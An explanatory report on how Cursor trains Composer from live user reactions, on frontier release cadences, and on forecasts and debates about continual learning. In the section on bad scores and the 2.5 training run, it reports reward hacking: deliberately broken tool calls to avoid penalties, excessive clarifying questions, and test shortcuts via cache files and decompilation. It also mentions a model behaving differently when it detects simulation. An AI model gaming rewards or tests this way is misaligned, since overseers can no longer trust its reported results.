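Composer does much longer tasks than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code across a whole project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates it.

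The company serves the current checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user. The editor records how programmers respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, declined to describe the rewards beyond saying that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's work. The training program then adjusts all the weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the new weights for significant regressions, using suites that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

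Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, as other developers do. It added the live loop because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model can also sometimes detect that it is in a simulation, and it then behaves differently from how it behaves with customers.

The live loop also saves the compute that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to generate the model's practice attempts. Cassano estimates that on well-run chips, generating them takes about a third as much compute as the training itself. In the live loop, the attempts are the replies that Cursor was already generating for its customers.

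Live reactions are also a poor signal because each user request produces only one attempt. In a simulation, Cursor can give the model the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, which separates a hard task from a bad answer. Training on live reactions therefore needs very large batches, and Cassano concedes that it is inefficient because many chips sit idle between updates. In simulation, Cursor could update Composer 2 between 20 and 60 times in the five hours that a single live round takes.

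Mistakes also do more harm in the live loop, where a bad attempt spoils somebody's work, than in a simulation, where it wastes some chip time. And the model has to be good before the loop can start, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide any reactions. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks called live training the "cherry on top" of simulated training, and Composer's later history supports his view. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that model's improvement to larger-scale training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 had.

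### Why the data has to come from the current version

Cursor could save itself some trouble by collecting a month of reactions and training on them repeatedly. It avoids this because of how the training method works. For each logged action, the program multiplies the reward by the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability, and then averages over all the actions:

slope of the average reward = average of (reward × ∂ ln *p* / ∂w)

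Here *p* is the probability the model gave the action, and *w* is a weight. The formula is correct only if the model being trained chose the actions itself. Researchers call such data on-policy.

Suppose a model can finish a line of code in two ways, A and B. The old version chose A 90% of the time, and after an update the new version chooses each half the time. The old logs contain nine examples of A for every one of B, so training on them unweighted would use A 1.8 times as often as it should and B only a fifth as often. Weighting each example of A by 0.56 and each example of B by 5 corrects this, but the few examples of B then have a large effect on training, which adds noise to an already noisy signal. Reweighting also cannot help with answers the old version never produced.

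Each update makes the existing logs more out of date, so Cursor has to deploy the new version to users before it can properly take the next training step. Shorter rounds allow more steps per week. Cursor's rounds took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab in 2025 and about five hours for Composer in 2026. Old data also makes it easier to overshoot. If last month's logs show that users like the model to ask questions, repeated training on those logs would keep increasing the number of questions, with no new reactions to show that users had become annoyed.

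Cursor's frequent updates therefore have little to do with keeping the model's knowledge fresh, and the company may not be able to maintain the pace. Users usually react to an edit Composer proposes within an hour. As agents take on jobs that last many hours, those reactions will come later, and Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the interval between updates again. If an agent works for two days before anyone looks at the result, a model developer can't collect on-policy feedback on that work every five hours.

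### Two ways to avoid a bad score

The rewards for Tab and Composer both included options that scored zero. Cursor did this deliberately for Tab, so that it would stay silent when it was likely to be wrong. In Composer, these options led to two kinds of reward hacking.

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. At first Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure loses 1. A task with a 30% chance of success is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call, worth 0, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1, attempting the task has the higher expected reward.

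The other hack was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often good. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it receives no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it. The post doesn't explain the new formula or how many versions with this habit reached users.

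Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and their complaints help Cursor fix its rewards. The Composer 2.5 training run gives some support to the point about simulations. Cursor had deleted features from existing programs and asked the model to rebuild them. In one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. The tests counted the work as correct, but Cursor found the shortcuts with automated monitoring tools.

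But the argument also assumes that users can see when something is wrong. They often can when a program doesn't run, but much less often when it has a security hole, which may stay in a codebase for years without anyone complaining. In the simulated travel-booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, users who couldn't see that the booking had failed rewarded the chatbot for reporting success. Cursor's rewards come from unusually well-informed users, but those users can still respond only to what they notice.

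### How much Composer improved

Cursor tested an updated version of Composer 1.5 by giving it to some Auto users and comparing them with others. With the update, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and replies arrived 10.3% sooner.

These gains are modest but probably not due to chance. If 80% of edits normally persist, a 2.28% relative rise would bring that to about 81.8%. Cursor would need roughly 7,300 edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and it has far more. The choice of measures is a greater concern. Cursor trains on reactions like persistent edits and dissatisfied messages, so these measures are likely to improve even if the reward misses something important. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o had the same weakness. An independent measure, such as the number of bugs programmers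 found in the code a month later, would be more convincing, but Cursor reported none.

### A service for other companies

Trajectory, a start-up that raised $15 million in its first funding round, sells a similar loop to companies that don't want to build their own. AI Engineer's *Trajectory* describes how its software records what users do with an AI product, including corrections, edits and repeated requests. The customer decides which records enter training, and the new weights must pass the customer's own tests and approval before the public uses them. Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* lists the legal software company Harvey and the customer-service company Decagon among Trajectory's clients, and reports the start-up's claim that some deployments are already in production.

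Under this arrangement, how often the weights change depends partly on the customer's approval process. A law firm's supplier might want a person to approve every update, while a company selling a shopping assistant might rely on automated tests. Trajectory is also trying to train models on data that an earlier version produced, which would remove the need for a very fast loop. It uses a form of self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches the same model without it.

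Cursor used a related method for Composer 2.5. In its example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist in the middle of hundreds of correct calls. That one mistake hardly affects the final reward, which also doesn't show where the mistake happened or what the model should have done instead. To supply that information, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and looks at how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model without the hint to match the new probabilities for that turn only.

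### Weekly updates to frontier models

SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has the strongest claim to updating a frontier model every week, but the evidence is thin. Its chatbot model, Grok 4.20, entered public beta on 17 February 2026. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, a "Rapid Learning Architecture" updates the model weekly from real use, and Musk said major upgrades were arriving every week. BestHub's *Grok 4.20 Returns* also describes weekly updates but adds that the model came out without an official blog post. The only dated update Basenor mentions, Beta 2, arrived on 3 March, two weeks after the launch. Musk's remark could also refer to changes to prompts, tools or settings, so it doesn't establish that SpaceXAI was training new weights on users' conversations every week.

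SpaceX has since bought Cursor, as Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August, so it now owns a company that knows how to update a model every few hours. Its own recent Grok releases have been less frequent. Grok 4.5 came out in early July, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, describes it as the first model the two companies trained together. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing* reports that Grok 4.7 arrived on 21 September with a larger base model. In June, Musk had promised a new model, trained entirely from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. The three releases came five to six weeks apart, which is fairly close to monthly, but training a new model each month is different from learning from each user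 as they work.

OpenAI openly replaces some weights between named releases. In its *Changelog* (2026), it promises regular updates to the snapshot behind chat-latest, the API's name for ChatGPT's everyday model. OpenAI released or replaced this model and its predecessors nine times in total between 11 December 2025 and 7 October 2026. The gaps ranged from 13 to 62 days, and the last two were among the longest.

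Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how it produced these snapshots. They may be successive checkpoints from one long training run, as in Cursor's loop, or OpenAI may have fine-tuned each one separately. OpenAI did say that the weights had not changed when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026. Anthropic has tested intermediate checkpoints of Claude before a release, but its *Release notes* (2026) list models only by their named launches.

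### The time between releases

Named releases have become more frequent. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, with the reasoning model o1 in between. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, Gemini 2.0 that December, Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 in November 2025, at intervals of ten, three and eight months. By May 2026 it had Gemini 3.5 Flash.

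The developers' own notes give exact dates for the more recent models.

| Line | Releases counted | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, new version numbers | Nine, from GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to GPT-6.2 (18 November 2026) | 59 days |
| Claude Opus | Six, from Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) to Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | 60 days |
| All Claude models | Thirteen, from Haiku 4.5 (15 October 2025) to Haiku 5.5 (7 October 2026) | 30 days |
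| ChatGPT's everyday model in the API | Nine, from 11 December 2025 to 7 October 2026 | 38 days |
| Grok | Three, from Grok 4.5 (July 2026) to Grok 4.7 (21 September 2026) | 37 days |

The GPT count leaves out GPT-5.3, which OpenAI released as separate chat and coding models. Fable and Mythos count as one model in the Claude total because they share weights. The GPT-6.2 date comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

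Part of the apparent acceleration is a change in naming. OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o about every ten weeks under one name, and it now releases a numbered model about every eight weeks. Customers see many more version numbers than in 2024, but OpenAI may be replacing its main weights only slightly more often.

A short gap between releases is also weak evidence of how long the later model took to make. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 twelve days apart. Each company was almost certainly working on both of its models at the same time. Release dates don't show whether a model learned anything from its predecessor's users, either.

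The dates show that large developers can take a new frontier model through testing and approval several times a year, so the length of that process alone can't explain why a company would keep the same weights for a year.

### Frozen for five hours

By the definition used here, each version of Composer is frozen, though only for a few hours. When our programmer tells Composer about the removed function, the correction goes into the context, as with any frozen model. Cursor may record the complaint as a dissatisfied message, which would slightly lower the chance that later versions write the same code. But the reward is only a number, so it doesn't contain the name of the replacement function. Later versions will learn that name only if they try it and users keep the result, or if Cursor trains on the text of the correction.

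A single programmer also has very little influence on the model. If a session averages 50,000 tokens, five billion tokens contain 100,000 sessions, so one reaction is a hundred-thousandth of the training signal. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but the training loop it has described produces one model for everyone.

Cost clearly doesn't rule out updates of this kind. Cassano contrasts Cursor's tens of thousands of chips with the millions at the largest laboratories, so a frontier developer should be able to afford a similar loop, although Cursor hasn't published what its loop costs. Swapping the weights is easy, and the loop shows that automated tests can fit inside a five-hour cycle, at least when they measure coding ability.

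The rest of the problem is easier for a coding model than for a general assistant. A programmer can run the code and delete it if it fails, so keeping an edit is reasonable evidence that it was useful. Advice about a divorce can't be tested this way, and people may thank the model for a comforting answer that harms them. Cursor also writes the software that surrounds Composer, so it can test the two together before every release. An insurer with its own letter-sorting program built on an API can't retest it with a new model every five hours.

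The largest gap is in testing for dangerous behaviour. Cursor describes checking each version for regressions, but not testing whether an update has made Composer better at breaking into computers or more willing to help someone else do it. The extra danger may be small, because Composer 2 and 2.5 start from a Kimi model whose weights anyone can download. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a developer using the same loop on its most capable private model. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor has been training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, intended for more than coding. If Cursor runs the live loop on that model, it will need both a reward for work that users can't easily check and safety tests that finish before the next update.

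## What developers have said about learning after release

Cursor retrains its model on what users did, but each version stays fixed while people use it. Researchers and executives at the largest developers have talked about going further, with a model that improves on the job as an employee does. Nearly everything they have said is a forecast or a research aim. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI promise customers that a pinned version will not change.

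Developers' statements about continual learning are easy to misread because people use the term in two ways. In this report, it means updating a model's weights from new experience. Some senior researchers also use it when a frozen model learns within its context, so a company can call continual learning its main goal and still plan to freeze every model it releases.

### Two accounts from OpenAI

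In March 2026 Jacob Effron, host of the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*, asked OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the new companies formed to work on continual learning and the people who had left OpenAI to pursue it. In The Transcript Desk's edited text, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki agrees that continual learning is the key and says OpenAI is building it. But he is "a little confused" by the excitement, because he thinks GPT models have been capable of it since GPT-3, meaning that they can learn from what is in the prompt. Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning* reproduces the unedited captions, in which Pachocki supports this by citing the title of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

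On this view, pretraining produces a model that can learn from its context, and reinforcement learning makes it learn from context more efficiently. Pachocki said this route had brought the most progress so far, though it would need more ideas as well as more scale. He also advised businesses that reinforcement learning on their own tasks can work with little data, but that putting examples and instructions in the prompt works with even less. He was not sure that most companies should copy a developer's training pipeline. Trajectory's business depends on companies choosing to do that kind of training.

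His colleague Yann Dubois, who co-leads OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team, was less satisfied when he spoke soon after the release of GPT-5.5. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he says that OpenAI hasn't "quite cracked it yet" and that the memories in Codex, its coding assistant, help but are not the end state. He says a model may be more useful than most new employees on its first day at a company, but its usefulness then stays roughly flat while the employee's grows.

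Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a model does 10 units of work a month, and a new employee starts at 4 and improves steadily by 1 a month. After *t* months they have done

model: 10 × t

employee: 4 × t + t² ÷ 2

The employee works faster than the model after six months and has done more total work after twelve. The developer will probably replace the model with a more productive one within that year, but the new model will start with no more information about the company than the old one did.

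Dubois was surprised that the problem was still unsolved. When ChatGPT launched, he and some friends considered founding a company to work on memory and continual learning, and they expected OpenAI to solve it quickly because it had the data, the users and the models. Three years later, he couldn't fully explain the delay. Inside a company, permissions and privacy get in the way, since a model that learns from the personnel department shouldn't reveal that information to the sales team. But he added that OpenAI had not solved the problem for individual users either. He thought enough resources would solve it, which suggests that OpenAI had put more of them into other work.

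### Forecasts that models will learn on the job

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), aims to build a model that learns after release. A chapter of his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel is titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment". He expected current methods to improve for a while and then "peter out", because nobody yet understands how people generalise so reliably from so little. He estimated that a system that can learn as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. He called SSI an "age of research" company, so learning after release is an aim rather than a product plan.

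Anthropic's staff have predicted much shorter timelines. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a prominent Anthropic researcher, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. He didn't define "satisfying", and people might disagree about whether a much better memory file would count or whether the model would have to learn by updating its weights.

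Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was more cautious in an April 2026 conversation summarised in Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026). He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory as the problems still unsolved on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in every area. He expected AGI around 2030.

The strongest claims about learning after release come from small companies founded to pursue it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's model of it is always approximate and needs updating. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram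 Javed*. He proposes a cure based on continual backprop, a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used units so that a network can go on learning. Oak Lab is aiming for a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, so it is a long way from a product.

Engram's founders, who already train models for teams, want everyone to have a model that is always training. The Chinese team MindLab has released its own model and wants to make training a model as simple as using one, according to *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), a report by the technology news site 极客公园.

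All of these people have a stake in the answer. A company founded to build models that learn by updating their weights needs investors to believe that this is essential, while a company that has spent billions on the current method has reason to think it is nearly enough. Researchers with less to gain or lose are also divided. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was about "three or four or five" important papers away, while the continual learning specialist Bing Liu told Transformer that no system had yet shown it could find its own training data, work out what problem it faced and learn from it without forgetting what it had learned before. New designs such as Google's Nested Learning, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, have so far run only in models with about a billion weights.

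### The data that companies leave unused

Dwarkesh Patel has made the fullest case for updating a model's weights with what it learns in use. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimates that a developer uses 30–50% of its compute for inference, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of about 40% for Anthropic in 2025. Almost none of that compute improves the model, yet only real use shows what customers want, how their organisations work and where the model goes wrong. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom exercises but is never allowed to take an internship.

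The amount of unused text is large. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Malde estimated, without giving a source, that models process hundreds of trillions of tokens a day during inference. If the true number is 300 trillion, models process 20 times as many tokens each day as were used to train Llama 3 70B. Much of this text is repetitive, however, because coding assistants repeatedly reread the same files.

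Some consumer chats are used to train later models, so Patel's claim that companies throw this data away is too strong for them. It is more accurate for business sessions, which are probably the most informative about how work gets done. Developers need the customer's consent to train on those sessions, so a better algorithm alone would not make them available. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to customers who let the model train on difficult, valuable work, and to deny the best models to those who refuse.

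His essay also describes how the data might get into the weights by the end of 2027. An assistant would work alongside someone for a week, keeping everything that happens in its context. If the person gave it a thumbs up at the end of the week, the developer would train the base model on what the assistant had learned, and everyone's assistant would start the next week with that knowledge. Over time the model would get better at tasks close to those it already knew, then at tasks close to those.

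For the training step, Patel favours a form of self-distillation, as Trajectory does. The teacher here is the assistant at the end of its week, with the full context. The student is the same model with an empty context. The student writes an answer, and at each token the training program compares the two sets of probabilities. The usual measure of the gap, added up over the possible next tokens, is

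gap = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* is the teacher's. Suppose our programmer corrected the assistant about the removed function on Tuesday. When the time comes to name a function, the student gives the old name 0.8 and the new one 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9:

0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

Training reduces this gap by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The two already agree at most other tokens, so training changes little there, which should limit forgetting. This method also uses each session more fully than ordinary reinforcement learning does. A session of 50,000 tokens may yield only one reward, but it can yield thousands of comparisons, a few of which contain the lesson. Patel argues that training the model to predict the whole transcript would be worse, because people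 don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened each day.

One known flaw in the method is that if the student makes a mistake early in its answer, the teacher's probabilities for the rest apply to an answer the teacher would never have given. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the mistake onwards. The method's main attraction, that it needs no outside check on whether the work was right, creates a harder problem. The student learns to match the teacher, which relies on its context, so a false correction in that context would go into the weights as readily as a true one. The weekly thumbs up is a weak safeguard, since OpenAI's use of such ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people.

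Patel offers a more speculative idea that he calls dreaming. The model would build simulations of the work it has seen and practise in them, so that it learns more from a little real experience. He points to EfficientZero, a game-playing program that, after two hours with an Atari game, would probably beat a person with the same practice time. It plays out dozens of simulated games for every real move. Patel admits that an Atari game is far easier to simulate than a supplier deciding whether to accept an offer. He expects dreaming to use huge amounts of compute, so even if it worked, companies would probably reserve it for lessons worth a lot of money.

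He has also said that returns would fall as more copies of a model learned. The Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes his December 2025 remark that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less. A simple calculation shows why. If each agent has a chance *q* of meeting a particular situation, the chance that at least one of *N* agents meets it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

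When each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a situation, the chance that at least one of them meets it is 63% with 1,000 agents and over 99.99% with 10,000, so increasing the number to a million adds almost nothing. For a one-in-a-million situation, the chance is 0.1% with 1,000 agents and 63% with a million. A respondent quoted on the same site accepts Patel's point for consulting but argues that many jobs involve many rare situations, which matter most if an AI is to replace a person completely. The value of learning from millions of users therefore varies a good deal between occupations.

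### Whether a long context is enough

Amodei argued the opposite to Patel in February 2026. Patel asked when an AI could match his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei replied that a capable model could look at earlier interviews, the history of edits and the reactions online, ask the staff questions, and do the job from that. He said learning in context is like learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". Broad training gives the model far more general knowledge than any person has, and a context of a million tokens adds material that would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought the two together might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that they would bring in trillions of dollars in revenue even if they fell short of it.

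Amodei's best evidence was coding. He said the lack of a year's experience at the company does not rank high among the complaints he hears about Claude Code. Patel answered that coding is unusual because the codebase is a written record of what the team knows. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because a new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase that the model can understand by reading it. The disagreement then becomes how much of a job people have written down, or could write down. That may be most of a programmer's job but much less of the job of Patel's editors, who learn partly by watching him reject their work.

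Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem and said that Anthropic was working on it. The difficulty depends on how much of a job the model has to remember. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 15 million words in six months, or roughly 20 million tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the cache for that many tokens would take about 6.5 TB, nearly fifty times the size of the weights. Serving one user would require about 80 H100 chips, at around $160 an hour. Newer designs compress the cache heavily, and no employee remembers every word, so this is closer to an upper limit for text. Video needs many more tokens, around a million an hour by Patel's estimate, so a model editing his interviews could not fit one three-hour interview in a million-token context, let alone the earlier ones.

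Patel doubted that contexts would keep growing. He said they went from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo between 2020 and 2023, and had stayed in roughly the same range since. That understates the change, because several developers now offer one or two million. His stronger point was that people find models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei suggested that this happens when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, and that training on longer contexts would fix it. In his essay, Patel treats this answer as a warning and asks why skills learned on office exercises would carry over to building a company if skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark.

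His other objection is that some knowledge doesn't fit into notes. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one reads the advice left by earlier students, tries the instrument once, adds some advice and leaves. No student will play well on the first attempt, however long the line. The comparison fits a frontier model poorly, because the model has already practised an enormous number of tasks and is closer to a trained musician reading notes about a new band. The bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues also showed that models gain measurably from written lessons. Patel is probably right about skills the model lacks altogether, but his argument is much weaker for facts and preferences, which make up a large part of what a new employee learns.

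Others share Amodei's position. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers can't resist. He thinks scaling up current systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free", as Transformer reports. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, discussed memory with Effron the day after the company's developer conference in May 2026, in *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. He said that when a company serves so many people, keeping memory in something like a file system is more practical than keeping it in the weights. This matches the costs of serving private copies, but it has little bearing on an update that everyone shares. Google does use feedback for shared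 updates. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, from the same month, the programme's leaders discuss feedback from products as part of improving the model.

Learning in context may also help with changing the weights. In July 2026, Stephanie Chan presented results at ICML, a large machine learning conference, on whether it can reduce catastrophic forgetting. Chan's idea in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* is that a model that can tell from its context what task it is doing needs to change fewer weights to learn from that task. Patel's weekly scheme also depends on combining learning in context with changing the weights, because the assistant can't teach the base model anything it failed to learn in context.

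### Whether models should learn after release at all

In Amodei's other interview that month, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked how fixed an AI's values would be once millions of copies were at work. Amodei answered that agents currently have fixed weights, so across many situations "it's like it's the same person", and this has made alignment easier. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, doubted that it was necessary, and raised the possibility of making AI safe "by not having them do continual learning". He said countries might agree by treaty to take one path and avoid the other. He was sceptical about that too, but said it at least didn't seem "dead on arrival".

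In the same month, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. The two statements are compatible, because a company can study something it decides not to release. But a company that held back alone would be at a disadvantage if its rivals' models were improving every week, which may be why he spoke of treaties. A treaty would also have to define what it forbids, which would be difficult because Cursor's updates already do some of what people want from continual learning, and a government could not easily distinguish them from ordinary releases.

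Patel expects competition to push the other way. Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally since February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, a developer that waited that long would lose four months of experience, and a rival with a weaker model could overtake it by releasing sooner. Developers do most of their safety testing between training and release, so learning from use would mean they lost more progress while testing, just as more testing became necessary. He also thinks the company with the most users would pull further ahead, because its model would learn from more work.

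He concludes that governments should not write the present sequence of train, test and release into law. He would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections to a single check before release. He knows of little research on how to keep a model well behaved while its weights keep changing. He compares the task to raising children, who leave home and come across bad ideas, and whose parents can only hope they taught them enough sense. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for a model that keeps learning.

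Lambert, who expects scaling to make continual learning unnecessary, also worries about who would own the feedback. Social media feeds already adjust to each person in real time, and he thinks "a rapid and personalized feedback loop" into a company's AI opens the way to other dystopian outcomes. He would welcome the technology if companies' interests matched their users', but would rather companies not offer it to the public on the present path. Patel's account of the business side gives this worry some support. Programmers can now easily start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Once a model had learned a company's habits over several months, replacing it would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the developer could charge more. Notes in a text file don't make switching harder in this way, because another company's model can read them.

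In his interview with Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance, because people find it very hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He expected companies to become much more careful about safety once their systems started to feel powerful. This supports releasing a series of steadily stronger models to the public, which developers can do with frozen weights.

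The disagreement about safety depends largely on the one about context. Amodei believes that most of the economic value is available without continual learning, so giving it up would sacrifice fairly little and avoid a class of unsolved problems. Patel believes that an AI which only writes notes to itself can't do whole jobs as well as people, so giving up continual learning would lose most of the value. Neither has strong evidence yet. An employer could test this by giving a new hire and a frozen model with good notes and a large context the same job for six months, and comparing how fast each improved. Dubois's flat line is informal evidence for Patel's view, from inside a company that has bet on context.

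### How the forecasts have fared

By early December 2026, no large developer had announced a general-purpose model whose weights change as people use it. SpaceXAI came closest by claiming weekly updates to Grok 4.20, but it is unclear whether those updates changed the weights.

| Who and when | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | No solution within the next few years | Correct so far |
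| Sutskever, November 2025 | 5 to 20 years to a system that learns as well as a human | Open until at least 2030 |
| Douglas, for 2026 | Solved "in a satisfying way" during the year | No public sign of it, with less than a month left |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "good chance" of a solution in the next year or two | Open until February 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | About even odds of matching an editor with six months' experience in one to two years, perhaps three | Open until 2029 |
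| Patel, mid-2026 | Weekly learning from people's work by the end of 2027 | Open |

Other people's remarks during the year are consistent with the table. On 7 August, Patel was still writing about what would change once continual learning worked. In September, Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario he considered unlikely, in which models excel at anything people put into a benchmark but generalise poorly beyond it, and continual learning is still unsolved. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge's scenario and added that poor judgment and failure to check their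 own work might also continue to hold models back.

Douglas could still be right about the research. A method that worked inside Anthropic in the autumn might not reach customers for months, as happened with Mythos, and the company would then have to decide how to test it. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Outsiders can judge the forecast only by what companies release or publish, and on that evidence it has failed so far.

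Patel (2025) expected a "broken early version" of continual learning to appear before a proper one. Cursor's loop might qualify, although it learns only whether people liked a piece of work. A closer match would be an assistant that still remembered a correction after someone deleted its notes and cleared its context. Engram's team models can do something like this within a single organisation, but no company offers it to the general public in a frontier model.
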